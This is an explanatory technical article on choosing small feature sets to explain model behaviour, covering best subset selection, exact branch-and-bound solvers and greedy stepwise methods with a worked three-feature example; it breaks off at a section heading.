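# Sparse feature selection for explaining model behaviour: exact and heuristic search

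## Explaining a model's behaviour with a few features

Sparse feature selection explains a machine-learning model's behaviour by naming a small number of features, inside the model or in its input, that account for that behaviour. The behaviour might be a credit model's score, a chatbot's choice of the next word, or a property of the chatbot's answer, such as whether it is true. The features are chosen from a pool that can run to hundreds of thousands. Statisticians have long selected small sets of variables for regression models (Hastie, Tibshirani and Tibshirani, in *Best Subset, Forward Stepwise, or Lasso?*, trace the classical methods to at least 1967), and researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained models work, have adopted many of their tools.

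In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) searched for the neurons behind hallucinations, the fluent but false answers that language models give. They collected several answers to each of many quiz questions, sorted the answers into true and false, and measured how much each neuron contributed to each answer. They then fitted a classifier to these measurements, with a penalty that pushes most neurons' weights to exactly zero. Less than 0.1% of the neurons kept a nonzero weight. In Gemma-3-4B, a small model from Google, the published ratio works out at roughly 35 neurons out of about 348,000. A classifier using only those neurons was right about 76.9% of answers on the quiz set TriviaQA, against 62.0% for one using the same number of randomly chosen neurons. The selected neurons therefore carry real information about whether an answer is true, but this result doesn't show whether another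 method, or another batch of questions, would have selected the same 35.

### What can go on the list

A candidate feature is any unit that may appear in the explanation, and the target is the quantity to explain. The oldest candidates are input variables, such as the columns of a table (income, age, missed payments), the pixels of an image or the words of a prompt. A table usually has tens or hundreds of columns, and people know what each one means, but an explanation based on input variables doesn't show what happens inside the model.

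A neuron inside the model computes a weighted sum of the numbers that reach it and passes the result through a fixed nonlinear function. The output on a given input is the neuron's activation. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which complicates explanations based on them. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, call such neurons polysemantic and attribute them to superposition, in which a network represents more properties of its input than it has neurons by spreading each property over a combination of neurons.

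Dictionary features are an attempt to undo that packing. An analyst trains a second network, a sparse autoencoder, on the activations of the first. Its encoder turns an activation vector x into a much longer list of numbers, and its decoder rebuilds x from the list. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) gives a common training loss:

‖x − decoder(encoder(x))‖² + λ‖encoder(x)‖₁

The left-hand term penalises bad reconstruction. The other term, a sum of absolute values weighted by λ, keeps most entries in the list at zero. Each position in the list corresponds to one direction in activation space, which is the dictionary feature. The intuition for this sparsity, according to *Position* (2025), is that a dataset spans a great many concepts while any single sentence or image contains only a few.

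According to a post on the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic's interpretability researchers publish, a short transcript can produce thousands or even millions of feature activations, many of them about syntax and the like. That is far too many to read, so someone has to choose which ones to examine.

Whether neurons combine arbitrary meanings is now in dispute. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the startup Goodfire argued that people had misread the classic evidence that they do. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports his estimate that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model, have one main meaning. In 2023 he had interpreted 1.7% of that model's neurons. His preliminary figure for a newer model, Qwen3-32B, is nearer 90%, though the blogger thezvi cautions in *I Can See Everything* that the 1.7% and 90% figures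 are not directly comparable. If Cammarata is right, a list of neurons is easier to read than most people had assumed, but no easier to find.

Circuit components are pieces of the model's computation. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat the network as a graph, with nodes for the parts and edges for the connections between them, and define a circuit as a subgraph that supposedly drives some behaviour. The analyst decides how fine the graph is, which greatly affects the number of candidate components. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) counts 234 components in Gemma-2-2B at a coarse grain, but 239,616 neurons. It also builds circuits from dictionary features, of which about 10,700 to 31,100 per example receive a nonzero score. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, which has only 156 attention heads and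 feed-forward layers combined.

### Predicting the target and preserving the output

Two quite different problems go by the name of finding a minimal explanation.

In the prediction problem, the analyst records the candidate features on many examples and looks for k of them from which a simple formula can predict the target. The analyst fits new coefficients for each set of k features, without altering the model. The usual tool is a sparse probe, a linear classifier that uses at most k of the model's internal units as inputs. Gurnee and colleagues trained such probes to identify, for instance, the language of a text, and retrained the classifier on the k neurons that a search had selected.

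In the preservation problem the analyst intervenes. The recipe is to keep some parts of the network, overwrite the activations of everything else with constants (zeros, say, or averages over a dataset), run what remains, and compare its output with the whole network's. Nothing gets refitted. Hadad and colleagues write the comparison as a yes-or-no faithfulness test Φ(C, G), which is true when the circuit C reproduces the full network G closely enough. "Closely enough" might mean that some measure of divergence between the two outputs stays below a threshold. The problem is then

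minimise |C| over circuits C ⊆ G, subject to Φ(C, G) = true

where |C| is the number of components kept. (There are weaker grades of "minimal" than this one, and most practical methods aim at those.)

In the prediction problem, refitting can compensate for a poor choice of features. If an important feature is missing, a correlated one can replace it with an adjusted coefficient. An extra feature also can't worsen the best achievable loss on the data used for fitting, because the fit can set its coefficient to zero. The preservation problem has neither property. Hadad and colleagues describe a toy network that combines six nodes by exclusive-or and whose output always equals the value of one node, v1. Keeping only v1 passes their test, but adding its neighbour v2 makes the set fail, because v2 then flips the output half the time and the node that used to cancel it is not kept.

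The two problems can also favour different features. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, give a very small example. A model has two internal coordinates that always carry the same value, and its output depends only on the second. A probe on the first coordinate predicts the output perfectly and implies that raising that coordinate by one will raise the output by one, but raising it has no effect.

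Something similar happens in real models. Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Guo and colleagues ranked dictionary features for this kind of task by a statistical importance score, then switched them off one at a time. Switching off the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability, while switching off the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. They chose this example after the fact, so the aggregate results are better evidence. Across four pairs of model and autoencoder, predictions from the model's gradients got the direction of the change right in 91–97% of the ablations that had any effect, compared with 17–35% for predictions from the probe. The comparison is slightly unfair to the probe, because a prediction of "no change" counted as wrong, and the probe often predicted no change for features active only at word positions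 outside its input. But the probe's limited input is part of the difference between the two problems. The experiment does not find a set of features that preserves the output. It mostly measures the effects of single features, which need not add up.

Researchers often choose features for how well they predict a behaviour, then publish claims about its mechanism. Gao and colleagues also intervened on their chosen neurons, multiplying the activations by factors from 0 to 3. Turning the neurons up generally made the models more compliant with false premises, misleading context and harmful instructions. This is decent evidence that the neurons affect compliance, but much weaker evidence that they are the smallest set that does.

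### The search as a formula

The prediction problem has a standard statement. Take n examples and p candidate features. Put the features' values in a matrix X, with one row per example and one column per feature, the target in a vector y, and the coefficients in a vector β. The support of β is the set of features whose coefficients are not zero, and ‖β‖₀ is the number of features in it. The loss measures how badly the formula fits; for a numerical target the usual choice is the sum of squared errors, ‖y − Xβ‖². Best subset selection, in the form that Hastie and colleagues use, is

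minimise ‖y − Xβ‖² over β, subject to ‖β‖₀ ≤ k

For a yes-or-no target, such as true or false answers, a classification loss replaces the squared error and the constraint stays the same. The analyst chooses k. As the textbook *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023) notes, the count ‖β‖₀ is not a norm (a measure of length), despite its notation. Doubling every coefficient would double a norm, but it doesn't change the count.

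Finding the coefficients for a given support is routine. *On best subset regression* (2011) shows that the constrained problem is equivalent to fitting every set of k columns by ordinary least squares and keeping the set with the smallest error. The difficulty is the number of sets. Choosing 8 features from 100 gives about 186 billion sets, which would take a little over two days to fit at a million fits a second. Choosing 8 neurons from the 348,160 in Gemma 3 4B gives about 5 × 10³⁹ sets, far too many to try. The problem is NP-hard in general, so most methods use a heuristic search, which returns a support quickly but doesn't prove that no better one exists.

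Finding a subgraph that preserves the model's behaviour is no easier. A graph with 32,491 edges has 2³²⁴⁹¹ subgraphs, and testing each one requires running the network again.

### Why two analysts may report different sets

If two analysts explain the same model with different lists of features, they may have searched the same data differently, used different samples, or tried to answer different questions.

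In the simplest case, the two analysts differ only in how they search. They have the same X, y, loss and k, but one adds features greedily and the other uses a penalty. The list with the lower loss is better, and unless the losses tie, at least one search has missed the optimum. This is the only kind of disagreement that perfect search would remove. It can even arise between two runs of one method. SHAP, a popular technique that divides a prediction into shares for each input variable, often estimates the shares by random sampling. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) held the trained model fixed, changed only the explainer's random seed, and got different explanations. Changing the seed caused more disagreement than retraining the model on the two larger datasets, but retraining generally mattered more on smaller ones, such as a set of German credit records.

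A different sample can change the list even when the search is perfect. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) repeated the search for hallucination neurons in Gemma 3 4B on bootstrap resamples, which are new datasets drawn with replacement from the old one. They measured agreement by Jaccard overlap, the number of elements two sets share divided by the number in their union. The average overlap on three question sets was 0.45, 0.47 and 0.69. For two lists of equal length, 0.45 means that they share about six entries in ten. Five resamples per question set is not many, but the result is believable because 19 of the 22 selected neurons had a close substitute outside the list, with a correlation above 0.7. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) likewise distinguish between variation in circuits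 due to resampling the data and variation due to the analyst's settings.

Cavus and colleagues labelled whole answers, whereas the original work labelled individual tokens. They also kept only the questions that the model answered correctly in all ten attempts or in none. They found 9 neurons on TriviaQA, compared with about 35 in the original work for the same model. The labels may not explain the whole difference, but the two teams were explaining slightly different targets.

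Circuit analyses involve more choices. Mahale describes an analysis by eight: the objective used to discover the circuit, the method for ablating the rest of the model, the corrupted inputs that supply replacement values, the metric, the size threshold, the wording of the prompts, the random seed and the graph's granularity. Most of these change the question being asked, but the seed, which in his study determines which prompts are sampled, does not. *CIRCUS* (2026) describes the result as a measurement problem, with no principled way to separate the robust parts of a circuit from those that appear or disappear depending on a threshold.

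*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) proposes a sensible order of checks to make before reporting that two methods disagree about input variables. An analyst should first confirm that both methods explain the same output at the same level of detail, then that they use the same baseline (the reference input for comparison) and the same rule for how the model handles missing inputs, and finally that both have had enough computing time. Some disagreements are instead about what makes an explanation faithful, and more data would not resolve them. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) contrasts two possible accounts, one requiring that the model's computation run through the explanation and the other requiring that removing the explanation lower the model's score.

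Changing the penalty used to select features may partly change the question being answered, as well as the search method. When Cavus and colleagues replaced the penalty on absolute coefficients with one on squared coefficients and took the same number of top-ranked neurons, at most a quarter of the original list reappeared. Hastie and colleagues argue that with noisy data the penalised fit is more than an approximation to best subset selection, since it also shrinks the coefficients it keeps and so strikes a different balance between bias and variance.

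### A running example

Three features are enough to make the common searches behave differently. The example adapts a simulation by Zhao and Yu (2006), in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, who built a third variable out of two others and generated the target from those two alone. Let x1 and x2 be independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and let

x3 = 0.6x1 + 0.6x2 + 0.529e

y = x1 + x2

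where e is independent noise, also with variance 1. The factor 0.529 is the square root of 0.28, which brings the variance of x3 to 0.36 + 0.36 + 0.28 = 1. The target has no noise of its own, and x3 plays no part in producing it.

The variance of y is 2, so its standard deviation is 1.414. The covariance of x1 with y is 1, which gives a correlation of 1/1.414 = 0.707, and x2 has the same correlation with y. The covariance of x3 with y is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, which gives a correlation of 0.849. So x3 is the feature most correlated with y, even though it is the only one y does not depend on.

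## Exact search: finding and proving the best subset

The running example has only three candidate features, so exact search can try every set. Alone, x3 has an R² (the share of the target's variance that a fit explains) of 0.72, and x1 and x2 each have 0.50, so exact search returns x3 at k = 1. At k = 2 it returns {x1, x2}, which excludes the best single feature but has an R² of 1, while either pair that includes x3 reaches only 0.78.

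With larger pools of features, exact methods avoid trying every set by proving that large groups of sets contain none better than one already found.

### Hard in general, easy in places

Natarajan proved in 1995 that best subset selection is NP-hard. This means that a fast method for solving every instance would also give a fast method for every problem whose answers can be checked quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists. A standard argument for the hardness starts from a puzzle already known to be NP-hard. Given 3m people and a list of possible teams of three, the puzzle is to decide whether some m teams from the list include everybody exactly once. It can be written as a data table with a row for each person and a column for each team. An entry is 1 if the person belongs to the team and 0 otherwise, and the target is 1 in every row. A set of columns can fit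 the target perfectly only if every row has at least one 1 among them. Any m columns contain exactly 3m ones, so a perfect fit requires teams that include everybody without overlapping. A method that always found the best m columns would therefore solve the puzzle.

This describes the worst case, and many instances are much easier. If the features are uncorrelated and on the same scale, each one reduces the squared error by an amount that doesn't depend on the others, so the best k features are the k most strongly correlated with the target. In *Best Subset Selection via a Modern Optimization Lens*, Bertsimas, King and Mazumder (2015) call a method tractable if it solves problems of realistic size fast enough for the application. They don't promise that the time grows slowly with problem size.

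The classical exact method is leaps and bounds, which Furnival and Wilson published in 1974. It relies on the fact that removing features from a least-squares fit can never lower its error. Suppose the best set of five found so far leaves an error of 50, and a fit on some group of twelve features leaves an error of 60. No five of those twelve can get below 60, so the search skips all 792 ways of choosing them. (This shortcut isn't available for faithfulness tests on circuits, where removing a component can turn a failure into a pass.)

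The standard implementation, the package leaps for the statistics language R, handles up to about 30 features, which have over a billion subsets. According to Bertsimas and colleagues, this limit is why most statisticians dismissed best subset selection as intractable. The package also needs more examples than features. Otherwise the larger groups of features can fit the data with zero error, and the comparison rules nothing out.

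### Switches and coefficient bounds

Bertsimas and colleagues got past 30 features by handing the problem to general-purpose optimisation software. They gave each feature a switch z_i, equal to 1 if the feature is in the support and 0 if it is out:

minimise ½‖y − Xβ‖² over β and z

subject to −M z_i ≤ β_i ≤ M z_i, z_i ∈ {0, 1}, and z_1 + … + z_p ≤ k

The first constraint forces the coefficient β_i to be 0 when z_i is 0 and lets it take any value between −M and M when z_i is 1. Problems like this, in which some variables are continuous and others must be whole numbers, are called mixed-integer programs. Bertsimas and colleagues estimate that solving the linear version became roughly 200 billion times faster between the early 1990s and 2013, with a factor of about 580,000 from software and 320,000 from hardware. They say that the gains for quadratic problems like this one were similar.

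The constant M is an awkward addition because best subset selection does not bound the coefficients. If M is too small, the solver finds the optimum of a more constrained problem, which may be a different subset. In the running example, the pair {x1, x2} needs two coefficients of 1. With M = 0.25, every coefficient hits the bound. The pair {x1, x2} then leaves an error variance of 1.125 and {x1, x3} leaves 1.100, so the solver returns {x1, x3} as optimal. If M is too large, the solver still works on the intended problem, but the search is slow and, according to Park and Klabjan (2016) in *Subset Selection for Multiple Linear Regression via Optimization*, can become numerically unstable.

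A safe M can come from the data. Given any decent solution, we can compute how large each coefficient could be in a fit at least as good, ignoring the limit on the number of features. This is easy to compute and gives a valid bound when there are more examples than features. Bertsimas and colleagues also suggest multiplying the largest coefficient in a good heuristic solution by something like 1.5 or 2, which works well in practice but doesn't guarantee a valid bound. Some solvers accept the rule "if the switch is off, the coefficient is zero" directly, without an M, although good bounds usually still speed up the proof.

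### Branch and bound

Most exact solvers work through the switches by branch and bound. The search keeps a list of nodes, each of which is a partly decided problem with some features forced in, some forced out and the rest free. It starts with a single node where every feature is free, and then repeats these steps:

1. Relax. Pick a node and let its free switches take any value between 0 and 1. The problem becomes convex, and so easy to solve.
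2. Bound. The relaxed problem permits everything that the original permits and more, so its lowest loss is a lower bound on the loss of every support under that node.
3. Update. Round the relaxed solution to a real support, for instance by keeping the features with the largest coefficients, and refit. If the loss beats the best so far, this support becomes the incumbent.
4. Prune. If the node's lower bound is no better than the incumbent's loss, discard the node and everything under it. If the relaxed switches all came out as 0 or 1, the node is solved and needs no further work.
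5. Branch. Otherwise pick a free feature and replace the node with two new ones, one with the feature in and one with it out.

The lowest bound among the open nodes is a lower bound for the whole problem. *A GPU-accelerated Nonlinear Branch-and-Bound Framework for Sparse Linear Models* (Lucas, Meng and Mazumder, 2026) defines the optimality gap as (UB − LB)/UB, where UB is the incumbent's loss and LB is this bound. When the gap reaches zero, the incumbent is proven optimal.

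Here is the whole search for the running example at k = 1, with M = 1.2 and the variance of the error as the loss. The relaxation at the first node gives coefficients of 0.467, 0.467 and 0.267. The first two are tied, and the search picks x1.

| Node | Choices so far | Lower bound | Incumbent afterwards | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0.299 | {x1}, loss 1.00 | branch on x1 |
| 2 | x1 in | 1.00 | {x1}, loss 1.00 | solved, as k is used up |
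| 3 | x1 out | 0.462 | {x3}, loss 0.56 | branch on x3 |
| 4 | x1 out, x3 in | 0.56 | {x3}, loss 0.56 | solved |
| 5 | x1 out, x3 out | 1.00 | {x3}, loss 0.56 | prune |

The search finds the best subset at node 3, but the gap there is still (0.56 − 0.462)/0.56, or about 17%, and closing it takes two more nodes. Processing five nodes is more work than trying three features one at a time. The method saves work when a bound near the top of the tree rules out a great many sets. On one problem with 16,000 features and k = 10, which has about 3 × 10³⁵ possible supports, a solver described below finished in 195 nodes.

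At k = 2, the same example needs only one node. The relaxed solution sets the coefficients to 1, 1 and 0, which is a valid pair with zero loss, so the bound equals the incumbent's loss.

The example also shows how M affects speed. When the switches can be fractions, the constraints limit each coefficient to at most M in absolute value and the sum of the absolute values to at most kM. (Bertsimas and colleagues point out that the second condition alone gives the lasso, so a lasso fit can supply a lower bound for best subset selection.) With M = 1.2, the first node's bound is 0.299. With M = 2, the bound drops to zero and is useless, because the coefficients 1, 1 and 0 satisfy the relaxed constraints even at k = 1.

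### Better lower bounds

Many exact solvers add a ridge term, λ₂‖β‖², to the loss. It penalises large coefficients, which can reduce overfitting when the data are noisy. It also permits a tighter relaxation, the perspective relaxation, which replaces each β_i² in the ridge term with β_i²/z_i. This leaves the penalty unchanged for a fully selected feature (z_i = 1) but doubles it for a half-selected one (z_i = 0.5). For a coefficient of 0.6, the term rises from 0.36 to 0.72. In the plain relaxation it would be 0.36 in both cases, so the relaxed problem could select small fractions of many features without increasing the ridge penalty. Penalising fractional selection raises the relaxed optimum towards the true one, without changing the objective value of any solution in which every z_i is 0 or 1.

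How much this helps depends on the strength of the ridge term. *Sparse Regression at Scale* (Hazimeh, Mazumder and Saab, 2020) compares the two relaxations for a version of the problem that adds a penalty λ₀ for each feature instead of fixing k. If M is at most half of √(λ₀/λ₂), as happens when the ridge is weak, the coefficient bounds alone give a lower bound at least as good as the perspective term alone. With a strong enough ridge, the reverse is true. Using both is safest, and in the paper's experiments, adding a tight M to the perspective formulation made the same solver more than 90 times faster.

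L0BnB, a solver by Hazimeh and colleagues, ran on problems with up to 8.3 million features. It solves each relaxation by adjusting one coefficient at a time, starting from the solution of the parent node, where one fewer feature has been fixed in or out of the subset. Most coefficients stay at zero, so the solver works on a small active set and checks the others only occasionally. It can prune without solving a relaxation exactly, because a quick calculation turns an approximate solution into a valid lower bound. Hazimeh and colleagues proved that the quality of this bound depends on the number of nonzero coefficients in the relaxed solution, not on the total number of features.

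Cutting planes are the main alternative. Bertsimas and Van Parys (2017), in *Sparse High-Dimensional Regression*, start from the observation that, with a ridge term, the best coefficients for a given support have a formula. Substituting it leaves a loss that depends on the switches alone:

c(z) = ½ yᵀ(I + γ Σ z_i x_i x_iᵀ)⁻¹ y

Here x_i is the column of data for feature i, I is the identity matrix, and a larger γ means a weaker ridge. The function no longer contains the coefficients or M. It is convex in z, so a plane tangent to it at one point never lies above it. The solver computes the loss at some support and uses the tangent plane there as a lower estimate of the loss elsewhere. It then finds the support with the lowest estimate, computes the true loss there, and adds another plane. The lowest estimate rises as planes are added, until it meets the best true loss found, which proves optimality.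 Finding the support with the lowest estimate is an integer linear problem, which commercial solvers handle well.

Bertsimas and Van Parys used a cutting-plane method to solve synthetic problems with examples and features both in the hundreds of thousands to proven optimality in seconds, faster than the lasso. But Hazimeh and colleagues found that this method and others built on commercial solvers couldn't finish typical instances with around 10,000 features in two hours. They report that the cutting-plane method does well when there are many examples, the ridge penalty is strong and the features are only weakly correlated.

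The original results fit that account. Bertsimas and Van Parys found that their solver was fast and recovered the true support once the number of examples passed a threshold. With fewer examples, the running time grew in proportion to the number of possible supports, much as it would if the solver tried every set. A plausible reason is that plentiful data separate the best support clearly from the others, so crude bounds are enough to discard them. With few examples, many supports have almost the same loss, and the solver has to split the problem very finely before any bound can distinguish them.

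### Finding the answer and proving it

Bertsimas and colleagues tracked the solver's progress on a medical dataset with 350 diabetes patients and 64 features. With k at 6 or 7, it found the optimal subset within a few seconds, then took another 10 to 20 minutes to prove that the subset was optimal. Park and Klabjan saw the same pattern with their formulation. Most of the running time went into raising the lower bound, while the solution did not change.

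The same experiments suggest that a quick method without a proof may not be enough. Bertsimas and colleagues ran a fast heuristic that repeatedly takes a gradient step and keeps the k largest coefficients. On the diabetes data, at four values of k between 9 and 57, the best of fifty random starts had a loss 13–19% above the lowest that any method found. Starting from that solution, the solver reached the lowest loss in between 2 seconds and 6 minutes.

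Wide data, with far more features than examples, were harder still. On synthetic problems with 30 examples and 2,000 features, the solver without a good starting point was 28–218% above the best known loss after 500 seconds. The heuristic alone also did badly, and only the two combined reached the best known loss every time. That loss is the lowest from three attempts and may not be optimal, since proving optimality for problems of roughly this shape took hours. The solver's early answer is therefore often right, but it is unreliable on wide data.

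An exact search that is stopped early still gives a bound on how much better the best support could be, which a heuristic can't. If it stops with a gap of 2%, no support of the permitted size has a loss more than 2% lower than the best one found. But the gap doesn't limit how different the features in a better support might be. Two supports with no features in common can have losses within 2% of each other, and an analyst who wants to publish a list of neurons probably cares more about which neurons are on it than about the last 2% of loss.

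### Searching the tree in batches

Liu and Lodi (2026) present the fastest solver for a broad class of these problems in *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches*. It handles both linear and logistic regression, so it also suits yes-or-no targets. Earlier solvers could compute a node's bound on a graphics processor (GPU), but they went through the tree one node at a time and returned to the CPU between nodes. GPUs are most efficient when they do the same arithmetic on a large block of data, so Liu and Lodi put the coefficients of thousands of nodes side by side in one matrix. A single large multiplication then does the main computation for all of them.

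Each node has different features forced in or out, so the nodes' data doesn't align. The solver pads the gaps with dummy values that sort to the bottom, which lets it use standard GPU sorting routines. It also rounds solutions and picks branching features on the GPU. The CPU only keeps the list of open nodes and determines which to discard.

They compared it with Gurobi, a leading commercial solver, and OKGLM, an open-source solver that uses a GPU on one node at a time. Every run had a three-hour limit. Percentages in the table are the gaps that remained at that limit.

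| Problem | Features | k | Gurobi | OKGLM | Liu and Lodi | Nodes (Liu and Lodi) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, linear | 16,000 | 10 | 100% | 229 s | 31 s | 195 |
| Synthetic, linear | 500 | 10 | 264 s | 1,065 s | 22 s | 6,089 |
| Synthetic, logistic | 16,000 | 10 | 32.5% | 7,790 s | 101 s | 3,865 |
| Synthetic, logistic | 500 | 10 | 27.5% | 69.6% | 4,348 s | 3,763,479 |
| Santander (bank customers), linear | 4,735 | 10 | 100% | 3,901 s | 52 s | 22,121 |
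| DOROTHEA (drug discovery), logistic | 89,989 | 5 | 868 s | 19 s | 34 s | 11 |
| DOROTHEA (drug discovery), logistic | 89,989 | 45 | 0.17% | 0.06% | 2,198 s | 15,873 |

Liu and Lodi's solver closed the gap on every instance they reported. It was usually ten to a hundred times faster than OKGLM on the harder instances that both finished. Batching adds overhead, though, and OKGLM was faster on the easiest DOROTHEA problem, which had only 11 nodes to process. Gurobi ran on eight ordinary processor cores, so the comparison with it partly reflects a difference in hardware. OKGLM is a fairer comparison, although it stops some of its bound calculations early, which may make its remaining gaps look worse.

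The synthetic problem with 500 features was much harder than the one with 16,000. Liu and Lodi generated as many examples as features, so the smaller problem also had less data, and neighbouring features had a correlation of 0.9. The logistic version took 3.8 million nodes. Branching and generating new nodes had become the bottleneck, taking about 73% of the time, while the GPU work that the batches were meant to speed up took less than 20%.

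Lucas and colleagues developed a similar solver for linear regression at about the same time. With 10,000 examples and 100,000 features, their solver was six times faster than L0BnB even before it began processing nodes in parallel. Commercial solvers ran out of memory.

None of these tests used the activations of a language model. Gemma 3 4B has nearly four times as many neurons as DOROTHEA has features, but L0BnB has handled far larger pools, so the number of neurons alone shouldn't prevent an exact search. Correlation between neurons is a bigger concern. Cavus and colleagues found close substitutes for most of their hallucination neurons, and such substitutes make a proof slow. More labelled examples or a smaller k would probably help.

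### What "exact" is relative to

A proof of optimality applies only to the problem as the analyst posed it, including the sample used. In one of Liu and Lodi's synthetic problems, the true support included feature 600. When they collected the thousand best supports (the same tree can do this with a looser pruning rule), feature 599 appeared in its place. The two features have a correlation of 0.9, and in a finite sample the wrong one can fit slightly better. Exact search will then select the wrong feature and correctly prove that the resulting support is optimal for that sample.

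The best subset also depends on the loss. Bertsimas and colleagues applied their method to both squared errors and absolute errors, which give less weight to outliers, and the best support may differ between the two. A ridge term is also part of the loss, so a solver that needs one for speed may be solving a different problem. In the running example, adding 2‖β‖² to the error variance makes {x1, x3} better than {x1, x2}, at 1.319 against 1.333, because x3 can stand in for parts of both other features and so needs less total coefficient. A ridge weight of 1 is too small to change the best subset. Liu and Lodi used a weight of 1 on their real datasets, which earlier cross-validation had favoured, but this was a strong penalty because they had rescaled every column to length one, making the weight as large as a column's sum of squares. Their coefficient bound of 10 on the same data was loose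 enough not to affect the selected models.

Filtering can do more damage, because it happens before the solver starts and the reported gap doesn't account for it. Bertsimas and colleagues, for one experiment, took a leukaemia dataset with more than 3,000 gene measurements and kept the 1,000 most correlated with the response. This was harmless for their purpose, since they then generated a new target from five of the features they had kept. In other cases, filtering can discard features that belong to the best subset. Suppose an analyst of the running example keeps the two features most correlated with y. These are x3 and either x1 or x2, depending on how the tie is broken. Exact search at k = 2 then has only one pair to choose from, so it reports a gap of zero and returns an R² of 0.78, even though the original features included a pair that fits perfectly.

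## Greedy search: adding, dropping and swapping features

The simplest search method is the filter from the last example, which kept the features most correlated with the target. It scores each feature alone and keeps the k features with the highest scores. *Submodular meets Spectral* (Das and Kempe, 2011) calls it the Oblivious algorithm because it ignores how the features relate to one another.

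In the running example at k = 2, ranking returns x3 and either x1 or x2, with an R² of 0.78, although the best pair reaches 1. Ranking would do worse if the pool also contained an exact copy of x3. The two would tie for the highest score, so ranking would return both, and R² would stay at 0.72. A similar problem could arise in practice, since most of Cavus and colleagues' hallucination neurons had close substitutes. Ranking is guaranteed to find the best set only when the features are uncorrelated.

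The other methods below take the existing set into account. They are greedy, meaning each step makes the small change that helps most at that moment.

### Adding features

Forward stepwise selection starts with no features and adds, at each step, the one that lowers the squared error most. Let r be the residual, the part of y that the chosen features leave unexplained, and let x_j⊥ be the part of feature x_j that they leave unexplained. The entry rule, as Hastie and colleagues give it, amounts to picking the feature with the largest value of

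|x_jᵀ r| / ‖x_j⊥‖

When adding a feature, greedy search chooses the one most correlated with the target after projecting out the features already chosen. Once x3 has been chosen, the search won't add its copy, because the projection leaves nothing of the copy.

Forward stepwise still picks x3 first, which cuts the error variance from 2 to 0.56. The part of x1 that x3 doesn't explain is x1 − 0.6x3. It has a variance of 0.64 and a covariance of 0.28 with the residual, so adding x1 lowers the error variance by 0.28²/0.64, or about 0.12. The figures for x2 are the same, so whichever one it adds, the search ends with an R² of 0.78 and the same pair as ranking. x3 would be useless if x1 and x2 were both in the set, but forward stepwise never removes a feature.

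The method takes very little computation. Choosing 8 features from 100 takes 772 comparisons, while trying every set would take 186 billion. Choosing 8 of Gemma 3 4B's 348,160 neurons takes about 2.8 million. One run also yields a set of every size up to k, each containing the one before. On problems with 500 examples and 100 features, Hastie and colleagues' implementation produced sets of every size up to 50 in 0.8 seconds. Their exact solver took about two hours, even with a limit of three minutes per size.

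Orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP), a close relative that is popular in signal processing, drops the denominator. It adds the feature with the largest |x_jᵀ r| and then refits the coefficients of all the chosen features. This saves the work of projecting every remaining candidate, but it undervalues candidates that overlap with the current set. Suppose feature A has a covariance of 0.3 with the residual and 0.9 of its variance is new, while feature B has a covariance of 0.2 and only 0.2 of its variance is new. OMP adds A, which lowers the error variance by 0.3²/0.9 = 0.1. Adding B would have lowered it by 0.2²/0.2 = 0.2. In the running example, x1 and x2 are interchangeable, so OMP returns the same pair as forward stepwise. (The names are a mess. Das and Kempe note that some authors call forward stepwise OMP.)

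The faster-to-compute score matters more for yes-or-no targets. Logistic loss has no simple formula for how much a candidate would help, so forward stepwise has to solve a small optimisation problem for every candidate at every step. *Forward-Backward Greedy Algorithms for General Convex Smooth Functions over A Cardinality Constraint* (2014) instead scores candidates by the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss starts to fall as a coefficient moves away from zero. For squared error, the gradient is proportional to x_jᵀ r, so this extends OMP's rule to other losses.

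### Dropping features

Backward elimination starts with every feature and repeatedly drops the one whose removal raises the error least. Ament and Gomes (2021), in *On the Optimality of Backward Regression*, use a formula that gives this increase for every feature from a single fit:

increase in squared error from dropping feature i = β_i² / γ_i

where γ_i is the i-th diagonal entry of (XᵀX)⁻¹, taken over the features still in the set. It is large when the other features can nearly reproduce feature i, so dropping such a feature costs little even if its coefficient is large.

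In the running example, the fit on all three features gives coefficients of 1, 1 and 0. Dropping x3 leaves the error variance unchanged, while dropping x1 or x2 would add 0.44 to it, so backward elimination drops x3 and finds the best pair. At k = 1 it does worse than forward stepwise, because it must keep x1 or x2, with an R² of 0.50, when x3 alone would have given 0.72. Backward elimination cannot restore a feature it has dropped, just as forward stepwise cannot remove one it has added.

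Ament and Gomes prove a guarantee for the case where the target is a combination of k features plus noise ε. Backward elimination finds those k features whenever

‖ε‖ < ½ σ_min × (the smallest nonzero |β_i|)

where σ_min is the smallest singular value of X, a number that falls to zero as some feature becomes a linear combination of the others. In the running example, this permits noise with a standard deviation of up to about 0.19, against 1.41 for the target, so the signal's variance has to be more than 50 times the noise's. The requirement is so strict because it covers noise that lines up with the features in the worst possible way. Noise that is independent of the features, in a large sample, raises every set's error by about the same amount and doesn't affect which feature gets dropped.

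The inequality can also be checked after the search. If the part of the target that the returned set leaves unexplained satisfies it, with the set's own coefficients on the right-hand side, the set is the best subset of its size. This proves optimality without branch and bound, but works only for very clean data.

But backward elimination needs linearly independent features, and therefore at least as many examples as features. For Gemma 3 4B's neurons, that means at least 348,160 examples and a correlation matrix with about 121 billion entries. It takes less computation to run forward stepwise selection until it has selected well over k features, then eliminate backwards from those. *Sparse Bayesian Learning via Stepwise Regression* (2021) proves that the backward stage then recovers the right features if the forward stage selected all of them and the noise is small enough. In the running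 example, three forward steps and one deletion lead to {x1, x2}.

### Undoing earlier choices

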